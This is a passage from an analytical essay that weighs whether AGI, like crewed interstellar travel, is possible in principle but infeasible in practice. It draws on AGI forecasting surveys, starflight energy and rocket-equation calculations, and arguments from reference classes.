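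Forecasting platforms give earlier dates for less demanding definitions. In July 2026, the forecast date for the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. To qualify, a system has to pass a long conversational test and assemble a model car, among other things, but it doesn't have to do every job more cheaply than people.

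### The missing 20%

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and members of the public. It asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), doesn't give the number of respondents for that question, but 264 experts and superforecasters completed both this round and the first one in 2025.

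The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

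The median expert gave an 80% probability. The institute also asked when this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The experts' median year was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

For someone who gave all the median answers, the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore 80% × 50%, or 40%. It doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s, and it reaches 60% by 2065.

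The other 20% includes cases in which AGI is feasible but the panel does not agree that it existed before 2100, so it is not the probability that AGI is infeasible. Governments might ban it, a war or pandemic might halt research, or development might take until 2105. A company might also build it but keep it for internal use, or sell it at six times the cost of a worker.

The panelists might also disagree about whether the same system qualifies. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls AGI a highly contested topic and warns that talk of it creates an illusion of consensus. For example, some of the researchers in the Cybernews results think AGI already exists, while others think it is years away or unachievable. A precise definition helps, but somebody still has to judge whether a system outperforms professionals in every occupation.

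As an illustration, suppose a forecaster assigns 4% to a ban, 4% to a catastrophe, 5% to a dispute over the definition, 3% to arrival after 2100 and 4% to infeasibility. These add up to 20%, but only the 4% for infeasibility supports the sceptic, and some of that might be for reasons other than compute. The institute hasn't published such a breakdown. For anyone who gave the median answer, infeasibility could account for at most about 20%, unless they expect the panel to declare AGI by mistake.

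Asking respondents to predict what other people will conclude creates further problems. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question of this kind because predicting how a panel will vote differs from estimating how likely an event is. A commenter replied that researchers sometimes ask about other people's views to get more honest answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that even the slowest scenario in the same question described something close to AGI by 2030, so people who expected less progress had no suitable option.

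### Has anyone asked about compute?

No published survey result appears to address whether a lack of compute makes AGI infeasible. The institute's 2026 survey asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary doesn't report the answers. Even if every panelist had named compute as an obstacle, that would only show that they expected it to delay AGI beyond 2040.

The institute also ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses some of their forecasts in an Epoch AI model that predicts when transformative AI will arrive. The model estimates R, the compute required, from scaling laws. The forecasters supplied inputs related to A, but they didn't say whether A would ever reach R.

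An older survey by Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, did let people answer "never". In 2012 and 2013, 170 people estimated when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040. About 4% of respondents said the chance would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%. Someone who answered "never" for 90% could still have thought AGI 80% likely, so that answer didn't necessarily mean they considered AGI infeasible.

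### How much weight the forecasts deserve

The samples may be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it recruits from. People at these companies see unreleased models and internal results, but they have a financial interest in AGI.

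Experts also disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A group with a median forecast of 80% can therefore include people who are almost certain of AGI and others who consider it unlikely.

Recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious about AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Later, in spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest METR time horizon, measured here at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed,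 METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The median expert also gave a 50% chance that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by 2030. If the horizon doubled only once a year from the May result, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

This doesn't show that the same experts' dates for AGI are too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group forecast the year's developments slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about how far those scores are from AGI.

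80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, but that none seemed especially reliable. Machine learning researchers aren't necessarily experts on power stations, chip factories or the brain. Few survey respondents believed AGI was infeasible, but the surveys don't show that they had worked out how much compute it needs.

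## Why interstellar travel is possible in theory and out of reach in practice

No known law of physics forbids a trip to another star. We can calculate the energy and fuel a trip would need from the distance, the ship's mass and its speed, and for some kinds of trip the totals are far too large to be practical.

### Distance and speed

The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.24 light-years away, or about 40 trillion kilometres, according to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, moves at about 17 kilometres a second. At that speed the trip would take

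40 × 10¹² km ÷ 17 km/s ≈ 2.4 × 10¹² seconds, or about 75,000 years.

NASA reported that Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, after more than 49 years of flight. Proxima is about 1,550 light-days away.

Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, calculates that a spacecraft would have to travel at about 25,000 kilometres a second to arrive in 50 years. That is 8.5% of the speed of light and around 1,500 times as fast as Voyager 1. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip would take 42 years.

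### The energy of motion

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. For a ship of 1,000 tonnes, a little more than twice the mass of the International Space Station, a tenth of light speed means

½ × 10⁶ kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules.

The world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so this is three-quarters of a year's use. The figure assumes that the engines waste no energy. If they also have to stop the ship at its destination, the total doubles to 9 × 10²⁰ joules, still with no waste.

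Millis (2011), in *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions*, treats a ship's kinetic energy as the lowest possible estimate of the energy a mission needs. A better engine wastes less energy, but kinetic energy depends only on the ship's mass and speed, so designers can reduce it only by making the ship lighter or slower.

Millis also estimated when there would be enough energy to send a 10-tonne probe to Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, and stop it there. He allowed 75 years for the mission, including the time for data to return. The ideal energy for the mission is 3.3 × 10¹⁸ joules. He assumed that world energy production would keep growing by 1.9% a year and that about a millionth of it would go to the probe, the same share of American energy that went into Space Shuttle launches in 1985. On those assumptions, the probe could leave around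 the year 2500.

That date depends heavily on the assumed share. The ideal energy for the probe is only about half a percent of the world's annual energy use, so a society that badly wanted to send the probe could find the energy now, but it has no engine that could use it.

### The rocket equation

A rocket carries its own fuel and burns much of it just to accelerate the rest. The rocket equation gives the result:

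change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass).

The fraction in brackets is the mass ratio. It equals e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed), so the fuel a rocket needs grows exponentially with the speed it has to reach.

Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, roughly the limit for chemical fuels. Most real rockets have a mass ratio (fuelled mass divided by empty mass) below 20, so at that exhaust speed they can gain less than 13.5 kilometres a second. Reaching a tenth of light speed would take a mass ratio of about e^6,700, a number with roughly 2,900 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

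Faster exhaust greatly reduces the fuel needed because it shrinks the exponent. The exhaust speeds in the table come from Bailer-Jones, except the antimatter figure, which comes from *The optimisation of low-acceleration interstellar relativistic rocket trajectories using genetic algorithms* (2017).

| Propulsion | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio to reach a tenth of light speed | Mass ratio to reach it and then stop |
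|---|---|---|---|
| Burning hydrogen and oxygen | 4.5 | 10²⁹⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁸⁰⁰ |
| Hydrogen heated by a nuclear reactor | 10 | 10¹³⁰⁰ | 10²⁶⁰⁰ |
| Fragments from nuclear fission | 5,170 | 330 | 110,000 |
| Nuclear fusion | 10,000 | 20 | 400 |
| Antimatter | 150,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Stopping squares the mass ratio, because the ship has to accelerate the fuel it will later use for braking. With fusion, a 1,000-tonne ship needs about 19,000 tonnes of fuel to fly past Proxima and about 400,000 tonnes to stop there. In the second case the exhaust carries about 2 × 10²² joules, as much energy as the world uses in more than 30 years. The fuel itself would supply that energy, but somebody would still have to collect the fuel and build an engine that could release it.

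The British Interplanetary Society designed a fusion ship called Daedalus in the 1970s. It would have weighed over 50,000 tonnes and carried a 450-tonne payload past Barnard's Star, six light-years away, at 12% of light speed, with no means of stopping. The first stage alone would have held 46,000 tonnes of propellant, according to *Project Icarus* (2010).

Daedalus would have ignited 250 fuel pellets every second for about four years. Laser fusion experiments have so far released about ten thousand times less energy per pellet. The National Ignition Facility, the first to get more energy out of a pellet than its laser put in, fired only one or two a day, according to Bailer-Jones. The average power of the best experiments is therefore about eleven orders of magnitude below what Daedalus needed. The fuel also includes helium-3, which barely exists on Earth and might have to come from the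 Moon.

Antimatter would almost remove the problem of fuel mass, but hardly any antimatter exists. Physicists can now make 15,000 atoms of antihydrogen in seven hours, according to World of Weird Things' *why space exploration doomers keep having public tantrums*. At that rate, one gram would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years. As the blog points out, these experiments aren't attempts at mass production, and a purpose-built factory could make antimatter much faster. Even a perfect factory would use at least as much energy as the antimatter later released.

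### Probes without a crew

The energy requirements of projects called "interstellar travel" differ by almost ten orders of magnitude. The table leaves out losses and braking.

| Craft | Mass | Speed | Time to Proxima | Kinetic energy (joules) | Share of the world's yearly energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | 723 kg | 17 km/s | 75,000 years | 10¹¹ | Less than a billionth |
| Laser-driven probe | 3.6 g | 20% of light speed | 21 years | 7 × 10¹² | About a hundred-millionth |
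| Millis's probe | 10 tonnes | 6% of light speed | 71 years | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.3% |
| Ship for many generations | 25,000 tonnes | 1% of light speed | 420 years | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 19% |
| Ship for one crew's lifetime | 1,000 tonnes | 10% of light speed | 42 years | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 75% |

Slow interstellar probes already exist. Voyager 1 entered interstellar space in 2012 and should pass within 1.7 light-years of the star Gliese 445 in about 40,000 years. It will have stopped working long before then, because its nuclear generator loses about 4 watts of power a year. When it reached one light-day from Earth, NASA had received no scientific data from it for several days.

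A very light probe could go much faster if its power source stayed on Earth. In 2016 the investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to push tiny probes to Alpha Centauri by shining lasers on reflective sails, and pledged $100 million towards a proof of concept. *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model* (Parkin, 2018) describes a design in which the probe and its sail together weigh 3.6 grams and the sail is 4.1 metres across. Lasers with a peak power of 200 gigawatts, spread over an area 2.7 kilometres wide, push the probe for about nine minutes. The push has to be that short because the beam spreads out with distance, and most of the light soon misses the sail.

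Each launch would use 63 gigawatt-hours of stored energy, costing about $6 million, and less than 3% of that energy would go into the probe's motion. Parkin estimates that the equipment would cost $8 billion, assuming that lasers will cost one cent per watt. At the current price of about $100 per watt, 200 gigawatts of lasers would cost $20 trillion.

Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes other unsolved problems. Researchers have combined tens of lasers into one beam in the laboratory, but Starshot needs vastly more and has to correct the beam for atmospheric turbulence millions of times a second. Researchers have assembled suitable sail material only at millimetre scale. A probe weighing a few grams also has to send a signal back across four light-years.

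Starshot has been on hold since 2024. The physicist Philip Lubin, whose work inspired it, calculates that it spent only about $4.5 million. Benford (2026), who led the sail team, puts the figure at $25 million in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* and says nobody has cancelled the project. He says the first phase looked for problems that would make the plan unworkable and found credible solutions to the main ones, but he accepts that these solutions are mostly theoretical and still need experiments. Lubin expects the work to take 30 to 50 years.

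Starshot is therefore a poor example of an infeasible project. It needs far cheaper lasers and better materials, but nobody has identified a resource it requires in impossible quantities. It would also achieve much less than most people mean by interstellar travel, since each probe would fly past its target in a few hours with no way to stop.

### Ships with a crew

A slow ship could carry people whose descendants would arrive centuries later. Millis assumes a minimum colony of 500 people and 50 tonnes of ship per person, or 25,000 tonnes. At 1% of light speed, the ship would reach Proxima in about 420 years. With fusion exhaust, it would need a mass ratio of 1.8 to speed up and stop, so the fuel would weigh less than the ship itself.

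Under known physics, this journey would be expensive but not clearly out of reach. It is harder to say whether the ship could keep its machinery, its food supply and a stable society going for four centuries. *Implications of Computerized Intelligence on Interstellar Travel* (Wiley, 2011) points out that no mission has ever had a crew who mostly live and die on the way, and raises the possibility of mutiny. Someone could reasonably believe that generation ships will never work, but because nobody has a formula for that risk, the claim would rest more on judgement than on calculation.

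A crewed trip within a lifetime best fits the description "possible in theory, infeasible in practice". Chemical rockets can't make the trip. With fusion, the 1,000-tonne ship would need 400 times its own mass at departure and an engine far beyond any that exists.

Some designs could reduce the fuel a ship needs. Bailer-Jones describes a magnetic sail, which would slow a ship by dragging against charged particles in space. If the sail did all the braking, the fusion ship's mass ratio would fall from 400 to about 20, not counting the sail's own mass. But the sail would have to be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and carry a huge electric current. Lasers could in theory push a crewed ship too, and Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) mentions Parkin's worked examples of such voyages in future centuries. A laser-driven ship would carry no fuel for the outward acceleration,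 but the lasers would still have to supply at least the ship's kinetic energy.

Faster-than-light travel may not be possible even in theory. The best-known proposal, which the physicist Miguel Alcubierre published in 1994, would distort the space around a ship instead of pushing the ship through it. It requires matter with negative mass, which nobody has found, although some laboratory fluids respond to a push as if they had negative mass.

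The novelist Jason Pargin has argued that interstellar travel will never happen, partly because nobody has a promising design for a warp drive. World of Weird Things replies that success isn't guaranteed, but that declaring it will never happen is just as unreasonable as promising it will. The lack of a warp drive also doesn't rule out travel below the speed of light.

### Why the case against a crewed trip is strong

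The case against reaching Proxima within a lifetime starts from the distance to the star, which is known and fixed. The distance and the length of a human life set a minimum speed, and that speed and the ship's mass set a minimum energy. This energy is a lower bound on R, the resources required, even for designs nobody has thought of yet. World energy use gives a rough measure of A, the resources people can supply, in the same units, so we can calculate the gap.

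The least certain input is the ship's mass. Every energy figure for the ship is proportional to it, so a reader who assumes a different mass can rescale the figures. They would fall by a factor of ten at 100 tonnes and rise by a factor of ten at 10,000 tonnes.

Even in this case, the trip may not be out of reach forever. The ideal energy to accelerate the 1,000-tonne ship and then stop it is about one and a half times what the world now uses in a year. If energy use kept growing at 1.9% a year, in about 270 years that would be 1% of a year's use.

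## Whether the comparison with interstellar travel supports the claim

The comparison between AGI and interstellar travel has no known author, and few people have argued for it in print. Wiley's 2011 essay on starships predicts that AGI will arrive first. A summary of it on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, comes closest to making the comparison when it ends by asking whether AI might turn out to be "as intractable as propulsion". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts more than thirty objections to worrying about advanced AI. None of them involves starships, but the paper does mention the claims that superintelligence is impossible and that cost will limit any attempt to emulate human thought in another medium.

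Other people mention AGI and space travel together without likening one to the other. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram (2012) guessed that AI would arrive gradually but that faster-than-light travel is impossible. *Fantasy Factory*, a podcast episode with the author Adam Becker, calls AGI and several imagined futures in space scientifically impossible. That goes further than the sceptics' middle position, which accepts that AGI is possible in principle.

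### Flying pigs, a monkey and Mars

Several better-known remarks resemble the comparison. Fodor makes the same logical point in his line about flying pigs, that something can be possible in principle and still never happen.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, repeats an analogy from the 1960s. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained that AI researchers counted every improvement in a program, however trivial, as progress towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Each branch brings the monkey closer to the moon, but it can't get there by climbing trees.

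The image of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon suits the view that language models are the wrong method, but not the view that AGI is infeasible, because people did reach the moon by building rockets.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was making a point about priorities, and his comparison doesn't imply that AGI is impossible, since Mars could become overpopulated only after people had settled it. Yampolskiy classifies such objections as "Too Far" and replies that safety research may take even longer than developing AGI.

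### What the comparison refutes

Some people have argued that because AGI is possible in principle, it will be achieved. Van Rooij and colleagues trace this reasoning to the start of the field. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an AI anthology in 1963, held that human thought is information processing and that people could program computers to do all of it. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already said that thinking machines existed and that in a "visible future" they would handle every kind of problem the human mind does.

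The physicist David Deutsch gives the most general version, arguing that any change to the physical world is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. *Travelling at the speed of light* recommends this as a framework for telling the achievable from the impossible.

A crewed trip to Proxima within a lifetime is a counterexample to careless versions of this rule. No law of physics forbids the trip, but nobody can make it, so "possible in principle" doesn't imply "achievable".

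The comparison doesn't refute Deutsch, though, because he sets no deadline. A launch in 2300, when the energy for a small crewed ship may be affordable, would fit his claim. The comparison is an argument only against the view that engineers can soon do whatever physics allows.

Even where the comparison holds, it removes only one argument for AGI. Hubert Dreyfus drew a similar distinction in the 1960s. He argued that a digital computer could simulate the brain's chemistry in principle but never in practice, because solving the equations for even the simplest reaction would take a prohibitive amount of time. He added that this didn't prove AI hopeless, but he thought it helped remove the only argument that gave any particular reason for hope. People who expect AGI today have other arguments, mostly from measured progress and plans for building it, which the comparison doesn't address.

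The comparison would be evidence that AGI is infeasible only if AGI shared the features that make interstellar travel infeasible.

### The brain as an existence proof

The most obvious difference between the two cases is that about eight billion people have general intelligence, while nobody has ever traveled to another star. It's easy to overstate the importance of this difference.

An existence proof shows only that what the existing thing does is possible. For instance, the interstellar object 'Oumuamua, which passed through the solar system in 2017, approached it at about 26 kilometres a second. At that speed, it would take about 49,000 years to reach Proxima. It therefore proves that interstellar travel is possible, but provides no useful information for designing a ship.

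The brain is a much better match for what AI engineers want. A 20-watt brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over its first 20 years, roughly what an American home uses in four months. Some arrangement of matter can therefore become generally intelligent on very little power. A sceptic can claim at most that general intelligence requires a power station when it is built in silicon, or by the methods engineers know.

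Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that, however the dispute about watts is settled, the difficulty is finding the program rather than running it. This distinction matters even though their theorem fails. A brain shows what resources are needed to run one design and educate it for a lifetime, but not what it takes to find the design, for which evolution is the only precedent.

Engineers have had mixed success with other existence proofs from nature. Birds showed that things heavier than air could fly, and people managed it once they stopped trying to flap wings. The human heart runs on about a watt and often lasts 80 years. Surgeons first implanted a complete artificial heart in 1969, but nobody has yet built one that reliably lasts for decades.

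A frequent reply is that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived only about six or seven million years ago. The final step to human intelligence took about 2% of the 300 million years that Cotra allowed for the evolution of nervous systems, so perhaps it wasn't very hard. But it happened only once, and humans would observe that it had happened even if it was very unlikely.

Unlike starship designers, AI engineers can study a working example, the human brain, and train their systems on what people have written. So the existence of brains weakens the comparison a good deal, even though it can't show that anyone will find a design for artificial general intelligence.

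### A known requirement and a physical minimum

The requirement for a crewed trip follows from a distance, a mass and a deadline, but whoever states the problem strongly influences how hard it looks.

The physicist and Nobel laureate Edward Purcell dismissed starflight as belonging on the back of a cereal box. He calculated that for a round trip at 99% of the speed of light, even with perfect antimatter fuel, each change of speed multiplies the required starting mass by 14. The ship must speed up and slow down on the way out and again on the way home, so it would have to set out at 14⁴, or about 40,000, times its final mass. With the same fuel, a one-way trip at a tenth of light speed, without stopping at the destination, would require a starting mass about 1.1 times the final mass. Centauri Dreams' *The Cereal Box* (2015) accepts Purcell's equations but objects that he defined the problem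 so that it would seem insurmountable.

Both sides can choose a definition that supports their view of AGI, too. Dettmers once required a machine that never makes a silly mistake, while Nvidia's chief executive uses a definition so loose that AGI has already arrived.

Anyone can calculate the minimum energy a space mission needs once its terms are fixed, but nobody can calculate the minimum computation AGI needs, even after settling on a definition. The biological anchors range from about 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime of learning to 10⁴¹ FLOP for the whole of evolution, and neither figure is a true limit.

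Not knowing R doesn't support the sceptic's fourth premise, that R is far larger than A, any more than it supports the opposite. A sceptic could fairly reply that this uncertainty isn't encouraging either, since R might be higher than anyone has guessed. That is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of AGI.

Starflight also has a minimum energy requirement that no invention can avoid, the ship's kinetic energy. The closest equivalent in computing is Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. To derive a minimum for AGI from this limit, someone would have to show how many bits a machine must erase to become intelligent, and nobody knows how to do that. The Ingenia Theorem was an attempt to establish a different kind of minimum, and it fails for the reasons Guerzhoy gives.

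Yampolskiy makes a related point about the physical limits on computers, which some people cite as a reason that machines can't keep improving themselves. He says these limits are no obstacle if they lie above human ability. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compared some of his colleagues to a bus driver heading for a cliff as fast as he can and telling the passengers not to worry because the bus will run out of fuel first.

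Russell meant to ridicule the driver who expects to run out of fuel before reaching the cliff, but the driver could be right. Whether he is depends on how much further computing can improve and how much computing AGI needs. Dettmers discusses the first at length, but his own figures for the brain suggest that the computing needed for AGI may be within reach.

### Whether the gap is closing

No craft launched since 1977 is leaving the solar system faster than Voyager 1, while the compute used for the largest AI training runs has grown about four- or fivefold a year. The gap between current capability and what is required therefore appears to be narrowing for AI but not for interstellar travel.

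Growth rates can mislead, however, as antimatter production shows. According to World of Weird Things, physicists can now make as much antihydrogen in seven hours as took more than ten weeks in 2018. That is a 240-fold improvement in about seven years, or roughly a factor of 2.2 a year. If production kept growing at that rate, it would reach a gram a year in a little under 50 years.

Hardly anyone would believe that forecast, because it extrapolates seven years of laboratory progress over more than sixteen orders of magnitude, with no plan for a factory and no account of where the energy would come from. The same objection applies to the calculation that computing would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in 20 years through fivefold growth.

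It applies much less to small increases in compute. Reaching 10²⁸ FLOP would take 20 times the compute of Grok 4's training run, which is less than two years of growth at fivefold per year. Companies are already building sites that could supply that much compute, and outsiders can count the chips and generators.

The Dreyfus brothers would object that adding compute may be like climbing a taller tree to reach the moon. If AGI requires a new way to learn, a company could multiply its compute by a thousand and still be no closer. This is a serious objection, and Marcus, LeCun and many of the researchers in the AAAI survey hold some version of it. But it replaces the original claim, that AGI needs more computing power than people can supply, with the claim that people lack the necessary ideas.

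### Who pays, and what other routes exist

Partial progress in AI earns money, which helps pay for the next system. A system that can do a tenth of a programmer's work is worth buying, whereas a ship that gets a tenth of the way to Proxima is worth very little. Wiley made a similar point about research in 2011, observing that AGI advances as a by-product of ordinary work on computers and the brain, while interstellar propulsion benefits less easily from work in other fields.

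Companies pay to put satellites into orbit, and their money has made launches much cheaper. But a better satellite launcher is still a chemical rocket, so this income does little to advance fusion engines. AI might have a milder form of the same problem. Customers pay for products that work now, and AI companies could spend that money on ever larger versions of those products and leave the method that AGI needs unfunded. The hundred-fold shift towards reinforcement learning and the sums that companies spend on experiments suggest that they use some of their income to look for new methods, though nobody can say whether they are pursuing the right ones.

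There are also more possible routes to AGI. A new engine for the same trip to Proxima can only reduce the wasted energy, whereas the proposed routes to AGI, such as copying a brain, rerunning evolution or training a network on text, differ in their computing requirements by many orders of magnitude. A sceptic can still answer that a long list of routes proves little if all of them lack the same ingredient. But ruling out any one route, as Thompson, and Coveney and Succi, try to do by extrapolation, can't rule out AGI.

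Starflight might also become feasible if we sent something other than people. In *The elephant in the space mission control room*, a 2025 forum thread that starts from Prisco (2025), John Clark suggests sending a small probe that could build copies of itself and a large data centre on arrival. One kilogram at a tenth of light speed has 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, about what a one-gigawatt power station produces in five days. That much energy is obtainable, although the probe would still need an engine and some way to stop. It would also need a mind, so this approach to starflight depends on AGI.

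### The size at which the comparison fits

The amount of computation a starship's energy could power gives a rough idea of how much AGI would have to require for the comparison to fit. The table assumes B200 chips at 40% utilisation and includes only the energy the chips use.

| Compute that AGI needs (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4's training run | Energy for the chips | Equivalent in starflight |
|---|---|---|---|
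| 10²⁸ | 20 | 3 TWh | Less than 1% of the energy of motion of Millis's 10-tonne probe |
| 10³⁰ | 2,000 | 310 TWh | About 70% of the energy of motion of that probe |
| 8 × 10³² | 1.6 million | 1.5 years of world energy use | Speeding up and stopping one 1,000-tonne crewed ship |
| 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion | 190 million years of world energy use | Speeding up and stopping 120 million such ships |

If AGI needs 10⁴¹ FLOP, it would be far less feasible than a crewed starship, so the comparison understates the difficulty. If AGI needs 10²⁸ FLOP, the comparison fails, since a single data centre now under construction could perform that much computation in a few months.

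The crossover is at about 10³³ FLOP with existing chips, and about 10³⁵ FLOP with chips a hundred times as efficient. So a sceptic who says that AGI is like interstellar travel is implying that AGI needs at least about 10³³ FLOP. That may be true, but the comparison assumes it when it was supposed to help establish it. The sceptic needs separate evidence for such a large requirement, and anyone who has good evidence of that kind doesn't need the comparison.

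### Choosing a reference class

One can also use the comparison statistically, by asking how often similar projects have succeeded instead of examining AGI itself. A group of similar cases is called a reference class, but AGI belongs to many of them.

Optimists like to compare AGI with things that experts wrongly called impossible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in 1901 that a machine able to carry a person through the air at will would require the discovery of a new metal or a new force, but the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. One of his arguments was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight and its wing area by only four, so large machines should be hopeless. The geometry is right, but lift also grows with the square of the speed. The doubled machine needs to fly only about 41% faster to stay up, and better engines provided that speed.

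In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good grounds, because the known method was to fire particles at atoms, and nearly all of them missed, so the apparatus used far more energy than the reactions released. Five years later chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Each split releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms, so the reaction can keep itself going. The first reactor ran in Chicago in 1942.

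Newcomb and Rutherford reasoned soundly about the physics of the methods they knew, but assumed the same limits applied to every method. The calculations that extend a scaling curve to estimate that AGI needs 10³⁵ FLOP or more have the same weakness.

But this reference class is badly biased. People remember Newcomb because he was wrong, and rarely remember the many experts who correctly said that perpetual motion machines would never work. A fair sample would include every confident prediction that something would never happen, and no such list exists.

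Sceptics prefer to compare AGI with technologies that have proved possible but remained impractical. Turning lead into gold is the clearest example. Physicists at CERN reported in 2025 that collisions between lead nuclei had produced about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold over several years, in a machine that cost billions of dollars to build. The United States spent about 15 years and a billion dollars on nuclear-powered aircraft before giving up in 1961, largely because the shielding for the crew was so heavy. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003 and has had no successor.

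Each of these failed projects had a cheaper alternative that did nearly the same job. Mines produce gold, ordinary jets could cross oceans, and missiles could reach Moscow. The alternative to AGI is people, who are good at the work and use little energy. A machine that needed $20 billion a year in computing to replace one employee would be abandoned, as Concorde was. The falling price of each level of AI performance makes that outcome less likely than it would have seemed when running o3 on a single puzzle cost $3,000.

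Simply counting years of failure doesn't work either. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of a first success within the next m years, after n years without one, as

chance = m ÷ (n + m + 1).

Researchers have been trying to build thinking machines since about 1956, so n = 70 and the rule gives a 30% chance of AGI in the next 30 years. Counting from 1903, when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation, n = 123 and the rule gives a 19% chance of a crewed starship in the same period. The energy figures make 19% impossible to believe, and the rule produces it because it depends only on how much time has passed. Real information about a project's requirements should outweigh almost any reference class. That information is decisive for starflight, but there is much less of it for AGI, so people fall back on reference classes and pick the ones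 they like.

### Which would come first

In his essay, Wiley puts the two technologies in order instead of treating them as equally remote. He imagines rerunning history many times and counting how often one invention comes before another. The bow would come before the aeroplane practically every time. The printing press would usually come before the steam engine, because a press is mostly wood and simple mechanics, while an engine needs a lot of iron and a better understanding of physics.

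Wiley gives three reasons why one invention tends to precede another, and applies each to AGI and starships:

- The earlier invention may be a part of the later one or a tool for making it. He doubts that AGI is a direct prerequisite for interstellar travel, so this matters little.
- The later invention may need a larger and richer society. In his view the world is already big enough to pursue AGI, while interstellar propulsion is a much harder thing to pay for.
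- The later invention may simply be more complicated. Here the case is mixed. The most basic interstellar engines may be simpler than AGI, but they take tens of thousands of years to arrive, so the equipment has to last that long. The fast engines are far more speculative.

He concludes that AGI will probably arrive decades, perhaps more than a century, before any starship. By then, he argues, nobody will bother to send flesh-and-blood people, because machines don't need food, air, gravity or company. He adds that uploaded minds, if they prove possible, could let people have the adventure too. Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) describes a paper in which Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter design a generic AI probe for interstellar travel.

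The weakest part of Wiley's case is his evidence that AGI is on its way. He notes that researchers were publishing forecasts of AGI, while no expert predicted that anyone would start building starships in a comparable time. But AI researchers have been making hopeful forecasts since 1957, and the existence of forecasts doesn't show that AGI is near. Wiley now prefaces his old essays with a warning that his views may have changed.

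Still, his ordering has held up well. In the 15 years since he wrote, AI has gone from winning a television quiz to solving research-level mathematics problems, while the best-known starship project is on hold.

Showing that AGI would come before crewed starships still doesn't show when, or whether, it will arrive. If crewed starships never fly, AGI could arrive in the year 3000 and still come first. Wiley's argument is a good answer to somebody who thinks the two are equally far off, but it leaves open whether either will happen. If the only practical starship is one with an artificial mind on board, as Prisco and Clark think, then building the starship includes building AGI, so AGI can't be the harder of the two.

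### Holding optimists to the same standard

Optimists have analogies of their own, and most of them also work as counterexamples and fail as evidence.

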